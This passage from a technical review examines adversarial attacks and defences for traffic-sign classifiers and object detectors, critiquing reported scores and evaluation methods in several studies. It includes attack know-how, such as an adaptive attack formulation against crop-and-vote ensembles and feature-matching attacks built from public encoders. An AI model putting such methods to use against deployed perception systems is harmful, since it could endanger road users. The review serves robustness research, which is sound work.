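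*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence that the order of learning matters. The researchers started training a network on blurred, low-contrast, nearly colourless images and gradually made the images clearer, roughly as a child's eyesight develops. The network then relied on shape almost as much as people do, and more than it did when the same image changes came in random order. Its accuracy under the strongest PGD attack was 39%, compared with 11% after ordinary training.

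But that attack was extremely weak. It could change brightness by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. The usual limit for small images is 8 steps. In the same study, adversarial training protected well against such attacks, but it did worse against random noise and took 4.6 times as much computing time. The study's own method also differs from Shah's because the network learned from photographs of the objects it would later have to recognise, first without detail and then with it.

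*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested more directly whether relying on shape protects a network. Its attack destroyed most of the texture in an image but left some of the edges. A transformer network kept 8 to 11 percentage points less of its clean accuracy than a convolutional network did, even though transformers tend to rely more on shape and so should have been less affected.

### Six combinations of training and test images

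Shah used 877 photographs in four classes (stop signs, speed-limit signs, crosswalk signs and traffic lights) and 520 images of octagons, circles, triangles and squares. Octagons stood for stop signs, circles for speed limits and triangles for crosswalks, which leaves squares for traffic lights. The match for crosswalks is doubtful because the Russian crossing sign is a blue square with a white triangle inside. A network that relied on the outline would label it a traffic light.

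All six models had the same small design, with three convolutional layers, and took images of 224 by 224 pixels. Shah planned to use 70% of the images for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. If the 70% applied to both collections, the sign-trained models learned from about 614 images and the shape-trained models from about 364, which would put the shape-trained models at a disadvantage unrelated to shape.

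To imitate physical attacks, Shah added pictures of tape, graffiti or patches of light to the images. In the "attacked" sets, half the images had such an overlay and half were clean. The paper gives each model a composite score that combines accuracy, computational efficiency and generalisability, with equal weights:

| Training images | Test images | Trained on signs | Trained on shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
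| Clean | Clean signs | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Clean | Half with overlays | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Half with overlays | Half with overlays | 0.65 | 0.41 |

Each row of Shah's table compares models on the same test, and in every row the model trained on signs scores higher than the one trained on shapes. Shah's overall ranking places the model trained on clean shapes second, just ahead of the one trained on attacked signs, but the shape model was tested only on clean signs, which is an easier task.

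Training with overlays raised the score on the attacked test by 0.28 for signs and 0.14 for shapes. Direct training on attacked signs, which Shah had predicted would be the best method under attack, also beat training on attacked shapes by 0.25. Accuracy in the written results follows the same order, with the model trained on attacked signs slightly above average and the model trained on attacked shapes second-lowest of the six.

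The paper nevertheless credits transfer learning with a crucial role in the results. The scores don't support this, and the experiment did not use transfer learning in the usual sense. A developer would normally train the network on shapes, fine-tune it on signs and then test it. Shah tested the shape models on signs without fine-tuning them, which meant a large shift from drawings to photographs. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence against using shapes as a first stage of training. The scores also can't support the claim that transfer prevented overfitting on the sign data, because these models were never trained on that data.

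### A score that seems to reward slowness

The composite score is the average of three numbers:

$$S = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{E-E_{\min}}{E_{\max}-E_{\min}} + \frac{A}{A_{\max}} + \frac{G-G_{\min}}{G_{\max}-G_{\min}}\right)$$

Here $E$ is efficiency, $A$ is accuracy and $G$ is generalisability. The minimum and maximum are those of the six models. The first and last terms run from 0 for the lowest value to 1 for the highest, so a model's score depends on which other models it is compared with.

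According to Shah, the model trained and tested on clean signs was the most accurate but the least efficient, meaning the slowest. If slowness counted against it, its efficiency term would be 0 and its score could be at most 0.67, but its published score is 0.9167. The calculation probably used running time as the measure of efficiency, so the slowest model received 1 point instead of 0. The three terms must add up to 2.75 to give the published score, so 1 point each for efficiency and accuracy leaves 0.75 for generalisability. That is plausible for a model whose generalisability Shah puts at 80%.

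The same arithmetic suggests that the model trained on attacked shapes was less accurate than random guessing, though Shah describes it as the most efficient and the best at generalising. Its score of 0.4070 means that its three terms add up to 1.221. If the best generalisation earns 1 point, only 0.221 is left for efficiency and accuracy together, so its accuracy was at most about 22% of the best model's. Even if the best model made no errors, that would be 22% accuracy, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four classes.

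Both results are inferences from the published scores and written descriptions, so a mistake in either source could change them. The results are consistent with each other, however. If running time counted as efficiency, the fastest model would score 0 for efficiency and exactly 0.221 for accuracy, which agrees with Shah's statement that its accuracy was the second-lowest.

Correcting the direction of the efficiency term would not rescue the score. With the inferred values, the clean-sign model would fall to

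$$\frac{0+1+0.75}{3} \approx 0.58$$

and the attacked-shapes model would rise to

$$\frac{1+0.22+1}{3} \approx 0.74$$

A model less than a quarter as accurate as the other would then rank above it. All six models share one design, so they should take about the same time to classify a sign. The differences in speed probably come from training, and faster training does not make up for failing to recognise stop signs.

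The meaning of generalisability is also unclear. Shah says the comparison considers how closely each model resembles the control, the clean-sign model. That cannot be the whole measure, because the control scored only 80% and another model scored higher. The scores in the table therefore allow rough comparisons at most. Separate accuracies for clean and attacked signs would be far more informative.

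### Too few test images and unoptimised attacks

A test set with 10% of 877 photographs has about 88 images, so an accuracy of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way. Only about 44 of the images in an attacked test have an overlay, so the margin for those is about 12 points. The paper gives one result per model, so the effect of luck in training is also unknown.

Testing on a mix of clean images and images with overlays hides how much the overlays reduce accuracy. Suppose half the test images have overlays, and a model correctly classifies 90% of the clean images and 60% of the whole set. Its accuracy on the images with overlays is then only 30%. If it misclassified every image with an overlay, it would still score 45% on the whole set.

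The overlays are a weak stand-in for attacks because Shah did not adjust their position, colour or pattern to make the model fail. They are closer to everyday wear and vandalism. Such damage is common on real roads, so testing against it is worthwhile, but a model that withstands it may still fail against an optimised sticker, as Rao and colleagues' random-occlusion network did.

Shah's third model was not adversarially trained in the strict sense. It was trained on tape, graffiti and light overlays, then tested on the same three kinds. Its higher score shows that training on a kind of overlay helps the model handle that kind. Leaving one kind, such as graffiti, out of training and then testing on it would show whether the model had learned anything more general.

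The description of how Shah prepared the images mentions adding an extra channel to make room for the fourth class, and rotating each channel by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. The extra channel was unnecessary because the number of classes depends on the network's output layer. If the program really rotated the red, green and blue channels by different angles, each photograph would have become three overlapping signs in different colours, which would obscure the outlines the network was supposed to learn.

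### Misread loss curves

Shah compared the models' training and validation losses to check whether they were overfitting or underfitting. When the model trained on clean signs was validated on attacked ones, its training loss stayed low while its validation loss fluctuated and never fell. Shah calls this underfitting, and uses the same term for the model trained on clean shapes and tested on attacked signs. But a low training loss combined with a high loss on a different kind of image indicates distribution shift, not underfitting.

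A quick drop to a low validation loss normally suggests that a model works well on similar images outside its training set. When the model trained and tested on clean signs showed this drop, Shah took it as a sign of poor generalisation.

The curve for the model trained on clean shapes is harder to explain. Its validation loss started low, although the model was supposedly classifying photographs of road signs after very little training on drawings. A four-class model that assigns equal probability to every class has a loss of about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), so a low starting loss would mean the model was already doing much better than uniform guessing. The validation set may have contained shapes by mistake, or the loss may have looked low only because of the scale of the plot.

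### A fair test of shape training

A better experiment would start with three copies of one network. One would have no earlier training, one would first learn drawn shapes, and one would first learn an equal number of other simple images, such as letters. The third copy is needed because almost any earlier training might help a little, whether or not it involves the shapes of signs. Every copy would then train on the same road signs for the same number of steps, once with clean images and once with real adversarial training against stickers.

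The German collection GTSRB has about 12,600 test images, so it would give a much more precise answer than 88 photographs. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error would be about 0.7 points if the images were independent. They show only about 420 physical signs, so the true margin is wider, but it would be about 4 points even if the classifier got either all 30 images of each sign right or all 30 wrong. Repeating each training run several times would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

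The attacker should optimise new stickers against each trained network, search for the most harmful position and run the attack until its success rate levels off. The researchers should report accuracy separately for clean signs, signs with optimised stickers and signs with a kind of overlay absent from every network's training data.

They should also sort the errors by outline. If shape training works for the reason Shah proposed, it should mainly prevent confusion between signs with different outlines, such as a stop sign and a speed limit. It should do little to prevent confusion between speed limits of 30 and 80, which have the same outline. An equal improvement in both groups would suggest the network had benefited from extra training in general. No improvement over the copy trained on letters would mean the shapes themselves had added nothing.

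## Sign classifiers retrained from public image networks

Shah tested networks on road signs without first fine-tuning them on signs, whereas Khan and colleagues used the usual form of transfer learning and retrained two public ImageNet networks, Inception-V3 and ResNet-152, on LISA signs. They then added random cropping, voting and a text reader, and reported 99% accuracy on clean signs and an average of 88% under four digital attacks. Without these additions, the retrained Inception-V3 classified only 8% of signs correctly under PGD, so the 88% average is weak evidence for transfer learning as a defence.

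### Two networks, 18 votes and a text reader

The group used 18 of the 47 LISA sign types and tested on 1,451 images. Inception-V3 and ResNet-152 each supply 2,048 features, so each network's new head for 18 signs has 2,048 × 18 = 36,864 weights. The group retrained both on randomly cropped images so that the networks would also recognise a sign from part of it.

The complete system labels a sign in up to four steps:

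1. Inception-V3 classifies the whole image, and a separate text reader looks for words such as "STOP".
2. If the text matches a known sign, the system returns that sign, even if Inception-V3 gave another label. (One passage of the paper sends such disagreements to the vote instead.)
3. If there is no match, the system cuts eight random crops for Inception-V3 and ten for ResNet-152, enlarges them to full size and classifies each one.
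4. The label with the most votes wins, and a tie is broken at random.

The table shows accuracy for each defence. The three filters and the cropping in the middle rows use Inception-V3 alone. MIM, the momentum iterative method, is a many-step attack like PGD, but it carries over part of its direction from one step to the next. C&W is the Carlini and Wagner attack.

| Defence | No attack | FGSM | MIM | PGD | C&W |
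|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (retrained Inception-V3) | 98% | 75% | 10% | 8% | 13% |
| JPEG compression | 88% | 76% | 23% | 24% | 87% |
| Fewer colour levels | 98% | 75% | 12% | 11% | 60% |
| Black-and-white conversion | 98% | 66% | 56% | 57% | 67% |
| Random cropping and voting | 99% | 84% | 53% | 58% | 89% |
| Complete system | 99% | 89% | 87% | 87% | 89% |

The first row shows that ordinary transfer learning gave excellent accuracy on clean images and an average of 26.5% under attack. FGSM, which takes only one step, did much less damage than the other attacks. The noise limit for FGSM, MIM and PGD was 0.1, or about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is roughly three times the usual limit of 8. With a smaller limit, the network would have classified more images correctly.

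The C&W attack searches for the smallest change that produces an error, so its images lie only just on the wrong side of the boundary between two labels. Almost any disturbance can push them back, which explains why JPEG compression raised accuracy from 13% to 87%. Reducing each colour to 16 levels did almost nothing against PGD, because the levels are 17 brightness steps apart and PGD's noise of up to 25 steps can easily move a value from one level to the next.

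According to the paper's abstract, the system outperformed older defences by up to 50% under MIM and 55% under PGD. These are relative gains, and the two figures seem to have been swapped. The system beat the next best defence by 31 percentage points under MIM and 29 under PGD.

### Attacks computed on one network

Khan and colleagues computed every attack on the retrained Inception-V3, then ran the resulting images through the complete system. They call these attacks white-box, but by their own definitions the attacks are grey-box, because they were computed without accounting for the defence around the network.

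The test was weaker still for ResNet-152 and the text reader, because the noise was optimised against Inception-V3. ResNet-152 has ten of the 18 votes, so when its ten crops all produce the same label, that label wins whatever Inception-V3 predicts. The 87% under PGD therefore depends heavily on how poorly noise made for Inception-V3 transfers to ResNet-152.

The results for individual signs support this interpretation. The text reader cannot help much with curve, merge and roundabout signs, which normally carry symbols. Yet the complete system recognised about 82% of them under PGD, while Inception-V3 with random crops recognised 58% of all signs. ResNet-152 probably accounts for most of the difference. The paper does not report accuracy for ResNet-152 alone, either under these transferred attacks or under attacks computed directly on it.

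A low success rate for transferred attacks is poor evidence that a classifier is robust. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depends strongly on the pair of networks involved, and that a low rate may mean only that the attacker chose an unsuitable source network.

The group also doubled the noise limit to 0.2. Accuracy for Inception-V3 alone fell to nearly zero under MIM and PGD, while the complete system did about as well as before. They concluded that the system withstands highly distorted images. But doubling the limit should do clearly more damage to the system being attacked, so the small change in accuracy suggests that the extra noise was still directed at the wrong network.

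Even without a stronger attack, the system handled some signs worse than its average accuracy suggests. Under PGD, the system recognised 97% of stop signs but only 73% of 65 mph signs, some of which it labelled as 55 mph. About half of the images it labelled "pedestrian crossing" showed some other sign.

### An adaptive attack on cropping and voting

Random cropping leaves the attacker only slightly unsure which pixels the network will receive. A crop of 280 by 280 pixels fits into a 299 by 299 image in 20 × 20 = 400 positions, and any two crops share at least 87% of their area. Cropping defeats ready-made noise mainly because it shifts and slightly blurs a pattern tuned to exact pixel positions.

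To beat the vote, an adaptive attacker would average over both the crops and the two networks:

$$\min_{\delta \in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[L\big(f_1(c(x+\delta)),\,y^{*}\big) + L\big(f_2(c(x+\delta)),\,y^{*}\big)\Big]$$

Here $c$ is a random crop enlarged to full size, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two networks, and $y^{*}$ is one chosen wrong label. Each step of the attack would draw new crops, average the gradients over them and change the image slightly. Enlarging a crop only blends neighbouring pixels, so its gradient is easy to compute.

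The vote has no useful gradient, but the attacker doesn't need one, because if most crops yield the wrong label, the vote will too. Choosing a single target label matters because wrong votes spread over many labels could still leave the correct label with the most votes. With 18 crops per step, 100 steps would take 1,800 forward and backward passes, which is little work for a graphics processor.

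The text reader is also made of neural networks, so the attacker could add a third term that stops it from finding a match. A physical attacker might cover some of the letters. An attacker could also concentrate noise on the text, although Khan and colleagues argued that text is hard to attack because noise is spread over the whole image.

Nobody has published an attack of this kind on the complete system, so the 87% is only an upper estimate of its robust accuracy. A later chapter of this research replaces the fixed set of networks with ensembles generated at run time. This makes the attacker's average harder to compute, but the ensembles still need the same test.

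### Quantum layers on frozen features

Several of the same Clemson researchers also tried replacing the last layers of a retrained network with a simulated quantum circuit. *Hybrid Classical-Quantum Deep Learning Models for Autonomous Vehicle Traffic Image Classification* (Majumder, Khan and colleagues, 2021) used frozen features from ResNet18 to separate stop signs from other LISA signs. The published accuracies are consistent with a test set of 46 images. Under PGD at the lower strength, the better quantum version classified 42 correctly and the ordinary version 41. At the higher strength, they tied. Under the strongest one-step gradient-sign attack, the same quantum version classified 33 correctly and the ordinary version 37.

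Majumder, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) report a much larger gain in the follow-up, *Quantum Computing Supported Adversarial Attack-Resilient Autonomous Vehicle Perception Module*. They used features from AlexNet and VGG-16, two older ImageNet networks. They trained on 182 images and tested on 49. The table gives the lowest accuracy each version reached under PGD.

| Features | Final layers | No attack | PGD, lowest accuracy |
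|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Ordinary | 96% | 23% |
| AlexNet | Quantum | 96% | 85% |
| VGG-16 | Ordinary | 96% | 19% |
| VGG-16 | Quantum | 98% | 10% |

Quantum layers do not protect classifiers in general, since they gave lower accuracy than ordinary layers with VGG-16. The 85% figure, recorded at an attack strength of 0.2, is also doubtful because the network did no worse at any strength up to 0.5. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker with a limit of 0.5 can turn every image into the same plain grey, which no classifier can label much better than by guessing, so PGD must have missed changes that would have fooled the network.

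One likely reason is that the circuit outputs only its most frequent measurement result, which gives the attacker a poor gradient. The circuit has just three simulated quantum bits, so an attacker could build a smooth approximation of it, compute adversarial noise on the approximation, and use that noise against the original. The group also tried more than 1,000 circuits, and with 49 test images some would look robust by luck. In a separate study of quantum transfer learning that included road signs, Khatun (2025) reported a significant boost from adversarial training, which suggests that the quantum layer alone was not enough.

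### Attacks built on the public network

An attacker who downloads the developer's public starting network has the encoder $g$, which supplies the features, but not the developer's head $h$ or the list of signs it was trained to recognise. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, showed that $g$ can be enough. The attacker chooses a target image $x_t$, such as a photograph of a 45 mph sign, and looks for faint noise that gives another image nearly the same features:

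$$\lVert g(x+\delta) - g(x_t)\rVert_2 \le \eta, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon$$

where $\eta$ is a small number. Any head that receives nearly identical features for two images will usually give them the same label, whatever task it was trained for. To avoid solving this problem afresh for each image, the group trained a second network to produce the noise.

They tested ten encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, each with a new head for one of three collections of everyday photographs. With the encoders frozen, the attack produced the target's label in 61% to 100% of cases on average, depending on which images the attacker and the developer used. They then fine-tuned six of the encoders together with their heads. The attack still succeeded 84% of the time on one encoder and more than 99% on the other five. They attribute this to fine-tuning changing a well-trained encoder very little.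 Retraining on road signs, which look less like the CIFAR-10 images, might change it more, but they did not test this.

Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, trained a small head on each of 11 public encoders, pre-trained on ImageNet, to classify German road signs from GTSRB. Average accuracy was 70.1% on clean signs and 14.2% under attack, with a noise limit of 10. The attacker prepared the noise using the public encoder and CIFAR-10 images, without any photographs of signs.

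Their defence combines two public encoders, fine-tuned on attacked images, with a third trained only on clean images from the developer's own task. It gives more weight to the more confident networks. On GTSRB, this raised average accuracy to 94.3% on clean signs and 70.1% under attack. As in the work of Khan and colleagues, much of the gain may come from adding networks that the attacker did not target. In a test on animal photographs, accuracy under attack rose from 35.5% with one encoder to 59.4% with all three, before any adversarial fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised it to 74.7%.

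The defence also did suspiciously well against a better-informed attacker. With one pair of public encoders, it correctly classified 79.2% of attacked German signs when the attacker targeted one encoder, and 84.7% when the attacker knew both. An attacker who knows both encoders can also use the simpler attack, so 84.7% cannot be the true robust accuracy. Neither attack was computed on the complete defended system.

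Keeping secret which public network a sign classifier was retrained from offers limited protection. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* found that attacks transfer much more readily between models with shared pre-training, and that secrecy is not enough when an attacker can send test images to the target. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) used several public image networks to make images that also misled closed commercial AI models, even as screenshots. These attacks alter digital images, and nobody has shown the same effect with a printed sticker on a road sign.

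### Clean accuracy without robustness

*Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026) is the most direct recent survey of fine-tuned networks, but it is hard to use. John and Behmanush fine-tuned three ImageNet networks on four collections of small images and attacked them at perturbation limits from 0.001 to 0.5. On CIFAR-10, ResNet50 had 92.4% accuracy on clean images and between 23.2% and 49.4% under PGD. On house numbers, which are closer to road signs, it had 95.3% on clean images and between 34.2% and 66.4% under PGD.

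But random noise also cut ResNet50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 51.2% or lower. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the lowest limit is a quarter of one brightness step, far too little for random noise to have such an effect, so a mistake in preparing the images seems more likely. The highest limit, 0.5, again lets the attacker turn every image grey, so a strong attack should have left about 10% accuracy with ten classes, not 23.2%. The figures confirm that fine-tuned networks can fail under attack, but they do not measure how robust the networks are.

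The case for ordinary pre-training as a way to save data is much stronger. Majumder and colleagues reached 96% accuracy on their two-class task with only 182 training images, and Khan and colleagues reached 98% on 18 sign types. However, the developer may have to retrain more than the head. Encoders that supplied general features to a small new head averaged 70.1% on GTSRB, far below what networks trained on German signs achieved in 2011.

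Ordinary pre-training has no comparable support as a defence. Retrained sign classifiers fell to 8% on LISA and 14.2% on GTSRB, in line with Goodfellow and colleagues' early result. None of the newer studies also trained the same network from scratch and attacked both versions equally, so pre-training could still help or harm slightly. The studies do show that attackers can use the public starting network to prepare noise without access to the finished classifier. These results do not rule out adversarial pre-training, because it changes the features themselves.

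## Object detectors built on an adversarially trained backbone

Developers usually build a detector on a backbone pre-trained on unattacked ImageNet photographs, but such pre-training gave sign classifiers almost no protection. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, used a backbone pre-trained on attacked images. This backbone and changes to the fine-tuning together raised a detector's average precision under attack from 19.0 to 32.2. They also re-tested three earlier defences and found that one gave no protection.

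### Three earlier defences under smaller attack steps

A detector can get an object's label or its box wrong, so its training loss has two parts:

$$L_{\text{det}} = L_{\text{label}} + L_{\text{box}}$$

An attacker can raise a detector's loss on class labels, its loss on bounding boxes, or both. Two of the earlier defences, MTD (2019) and CWAT (2021), use adversarial training. MTD trains on whichever does more harm, the attack on labels or the attack on boxes. CWAT balances the attack across classes, so that an image of a street full of cars does not produce noise aimed almost entirely at cars.

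The third defence, which Li and colleagues call AARD, comes from Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*. In their tests, MTD lowered a detector's average precision on clean images by almost 30 points. They attributed the drop to a conflict between training on clean images and training on attacked ones. When they trained a hardened detector for a few more steps on clean images, its loss on most attacked images rose, and the reverse also happened. AARD therefore uses a small network, the discriminator, to estimate whether an image is clean or attacked, and the detector applies a different mix of filters depending on the result.

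Li and colleagues attacked all three defences on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 kinds of object, 16,551 training images and 4,952 test images. They used 20-step PGD with a noise limit of 8 and a step size of a quarter of the limit, the most damaging of the four sizes they compared. Earlier tests had used FGSM, or PGD with steps as large as the limit. The table shows average precision for SSD, an early detector that finds and names objects in a single pass.

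| Training | No attack | Attack on labels | Attack on boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Plain adversarial training | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 |
| AARD | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 |

Dong and colleagues reported 41.5 for AARD under the attack on labels. Li and colleagues used the published code and weights with the same noise limit, changed only the step size, and got 0.7.

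Smaller steps let PGD search much more finely. If it starts from the unaltered image and takes steps of 8 with a limit of 8, each pixel value can only end up 8 lower, unchanged or 8 higher. With steps of 2, each pixel can take nine values. A finer search hurts AARD in particular because its discriminator has to detect the attack. Li and colleagues found that the discriminator detected only large changes and missed attacks made through several small updates. When it misses an attack, the detector applies its filters for clean images, which have no resistance. This would explain why AARD scored almost the same as the undefended detector both with and without an attack.

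MTD and CWAT gave real protection, but no more than plain adversarial training did. AARD's original score is still in use. In August 2026, *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* ranked AARD above MTD and CWAT on both clean and attacked images.

### The training recipe

All three defences started from an ordinary backbone. Li and colleagues changed the starting point and left the detector's design alone:

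1. Take a ResNet-50 backbone that someone has adversarially trained on ImageNet.
2. Attach the parts that locate and name objects, such as those of Faster R-CNN.
3. Train the whole detector on attacked images from the detection collection.
4. During this training, update the backbone at a tenth of the learning rate used for the other parts.

The new parts start untrained and need large updates. Updates of that size could overwrite the backbone's resistant features, and 16,551 images are probably too few to learn them again.

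To save computation, the group used "free" adversarial training. Ordinary PGD training uses separate backward passes for the noise and the weights, but a single pass can supply both the gradient for the weights $\theta$ and the gradient for the image. The free method uses both at once:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{det}}, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\big(\delta + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{det}}),\, -\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon\big)$$

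Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ is the noise, which the clip function keeps within the limit. (The group's optimiser adjusts the weights in a slightly more complicated way.) The computer repeats this four times on the same batch of images, so the noise grows stronger while the detector learns. The next batch starts with the noise left over from the last one. To keep the total work the same, the group cut the passes through the data from 24 to six.

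The free method performed about as well as full PGD training with ten steps, which took about ten times as long. Its average precision was 69.7 on clean images and 32.2 under the attack on labels, compared with 68.9 and 32.4 for the full method. The results depended on the number of repeats, and with two per batch the detector scored 75.7 on clean images but only 25.7 under attack.

Adversarial pre-training takes three or four times as long as ordinary pre-training, but Li and colleagues avoided this cost by downloading a finished backbone.

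### What the backbone adds

The next table gives results for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC under the attack on labels. SGD and AdamW are two standard rules for updating weights. In the rows that combine an ordinary backbone with adversarial training, the detector was first trained on clean PASCAL VOC images.

| Backbone | Detector training | Backbone learning rate | No attack | Attack on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
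| Ordinary | Clean images only | Full | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary | Adversarial, SGD | Full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Ordinary | Adversarial, AdamW | Full | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, SGD | Full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, SGD | One tenth | 67.9 | 31.1 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, AdamW | Full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, AdamW | Zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |
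| Adversarial | Adversarial, AdamW | One tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |

The rise from 19.0 to 32.2 reflects changes to the backbone, the optimiser and the learning rate. With SGD at the full learning rate in both cases, changing the backbone alone raises the score from 19.0 to 29.0, about three quarters of the gain. It also raises the clean score by six points.

The low learning rate is essential with AdamW. At the full rate, the adversarial backbone scores 21.2 under attack, barely more than the ordinary one, even though the detector is trained on attacked images. A frozen backbone does far better, so the damage comes from changing its weights too much. Rates between a hundredth and a tenth of the full rate give scores of 30.8 to 32.2, but at a fifth the score falls to 28.5. With SGD, the full rate lowers the score by only about two points. AdamW may do more damage because it rescales the update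 for each weight, so weights with small gradients can still move a long way.

When Li and colleagues combined MTD and CWAT with the new recipe, the detectors reached robustness scores of 30.8 and 32.2 respectively. Detectors with an ordinary backbone levelled off well below 32.2, even when trained for up to ten times as long. The choice of backbone therefore mattered much more than the choice of training attack.

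### Backbone against detection head

The group then trained three very different detectors on COCO, which has 118,287 training photographs and 80 kinds of object, including stop signs and traffic lights. The detectors were Faster R-CNN, FCOS, which predicts boxes directly at each point of the image, and DN-DETR, which uses a transformer to predict all the boxes together. The noise limit was 4. Each cell shows average precision without an attack, then under the attack on labels.

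| Detector | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarial training, adversarial ResNet-50 | Adversarial training, adversarial ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 | 55.4 / 32.4 |
| FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 | 53.8 / 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 | 52.0 / 32.0 |

With the same adversarially trained ResNet-50 backbone, the three detectors scored within 2.5 points of each other under attack. Replacing that backbone with ConvNeXt-T, a newer network of similar size, raised their scores under attack by 4.3 to 6.9 points. ConvNeXt-T was also more robust as an ImageNet classifier, with 48.8% robust accuracy compared with 36.4% for ResNet-50.

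The backbones in this comparison differ in design as well as robustness. A better-controlled test used two versions of ConvNeXt-T that different groups had adversarially trained on ImageNet, with robust accuracies of 44.4% and 48.8%. Detectors built on the more robust version scored 2.2 to 3.1 points higher under attack, so better adversarial pre-training helps even when the design stays the same.

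Li and colleagues suggest that noise grows as it passes through the layers, so a defence works best if it acts early. To test this, they split a ResNet-50 classifier into two halves with about the same number of weights and adversarially trained one half while freezing the other. Robust accuracy was 38.6% when they trained the early half and 9.9% when they trained the late half. This supports their explanation, but the experiment does not directly compare backbone and head, because both halves would be part of a detector's backbone.

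Sharing a backbone also helps an attacker. Noise built against one detector did more damage to detectors with the same backbone than to those with the same head. A public robust backbone therefore carries the same risk as any other public starting network.

### Earlier work on transferring robustness

The idea of transferring robustness from a larger dataset started with classifiers. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a network on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then fine-tuned it on adversarially perturbed CIFAR images for five passes through the data. Compared with adversarial training from scratch, this raised robust accuracy from 45.8% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.3% to 33.5% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. Pre-training on clean images gave no substantial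 robustness.

Robust overfitting probably exaggerated these gains. The networks trained from scratch reached 100% accuracy on attacked training images, and Rice and colleagues later got 57.7% on CIFAR-10 without pre-training, mainly by stopping training early. But their best result on CIFAR-100 was about 28%, so pre-training still seems to help there. These comparisons are rough because the networks and attacks differed somewhat.

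Two further experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues support the idea that the robustness comes from the pre-trained features. When they adversarially trained only the last layer on CIFAR-10 and left the rest of the pre-trained network unchanged, robust accuracy was still 46.6%. When they removed 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 from the pre-training images, a smaller network lost only about one point. The pre-training images therefore need not contain the objects in the later dataset, which is encouraging for road signs.

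Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, went further and dropped adversarial training on the new task altogether. Retraining only the last layer on clean images preserved robustness but lowered clean accuracy. Retraining everything improved clean accuracy, but the network lost its resistance. Their compromise was to retrain everything with a penalty for moving the features $g(x)$ away from those of the original robust network, $g_0(x)$:

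$$\min\; L\big(h(g(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\lVert g(x) - g_0(x)\rVert_2$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Li and colleagues' low learning rate has a similar purpose, but it limits changes to the weights rather than to the features.

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that robust ImageNet networks were more accurate than standard ones on clean images from other datasets. They did not report robustness after transfer, but they published the ResNet-50 that Li and colleagues used.

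### Later tests on signs and small images

*RPF-MAD* (2025) applied adversarial pre-training to German road signs, using adversarial contrastive learning, which needs no labels. The network learns to give similar features to two altered copies of one photograph and different features to different photographs, while an attacker adds noise to make this harder. The researchers pre-trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it on the GTSRB signs. Fine-tuning the whole network on attacked signs worked better than training only the last layer on either clean or attacked signs.

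The best version had 78.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on 1,000 test signs at a perturbation limit of 8, but an ablation in the same paper lists only 50.2% for the same method and attack. A different test set may be the reason, but the higher figure is unreliable until someone explains the gap. The comparisons are also mostly between pre-trained networks, so they do not show how much robustness a network would gain from adversarial training on signs alone.

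*Transfer Learning of Robustness for Image Classification Neural Networks* (Wünsch, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, measures robustness after transfer to a harder task. Wünsch adversarially trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and retrained them for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. For each correctly classified image, an attack searched for the smallest noise limit that caused an error. The table gives the median of these limits for one large network, in brightness steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

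| Training for CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy | Median noise needed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, from scratch | 52.8% | 4.6 | 5.6 days |
| Last block retrained on clean images | 10.5% | 7.1 | 36 minutes |
| Last three blocks retrained on clean images | 39.0% | 3.1 | 45 minutes |
| Last two blocks retrained on attacked images | 47.8% | 5.6 | About 14 hours |

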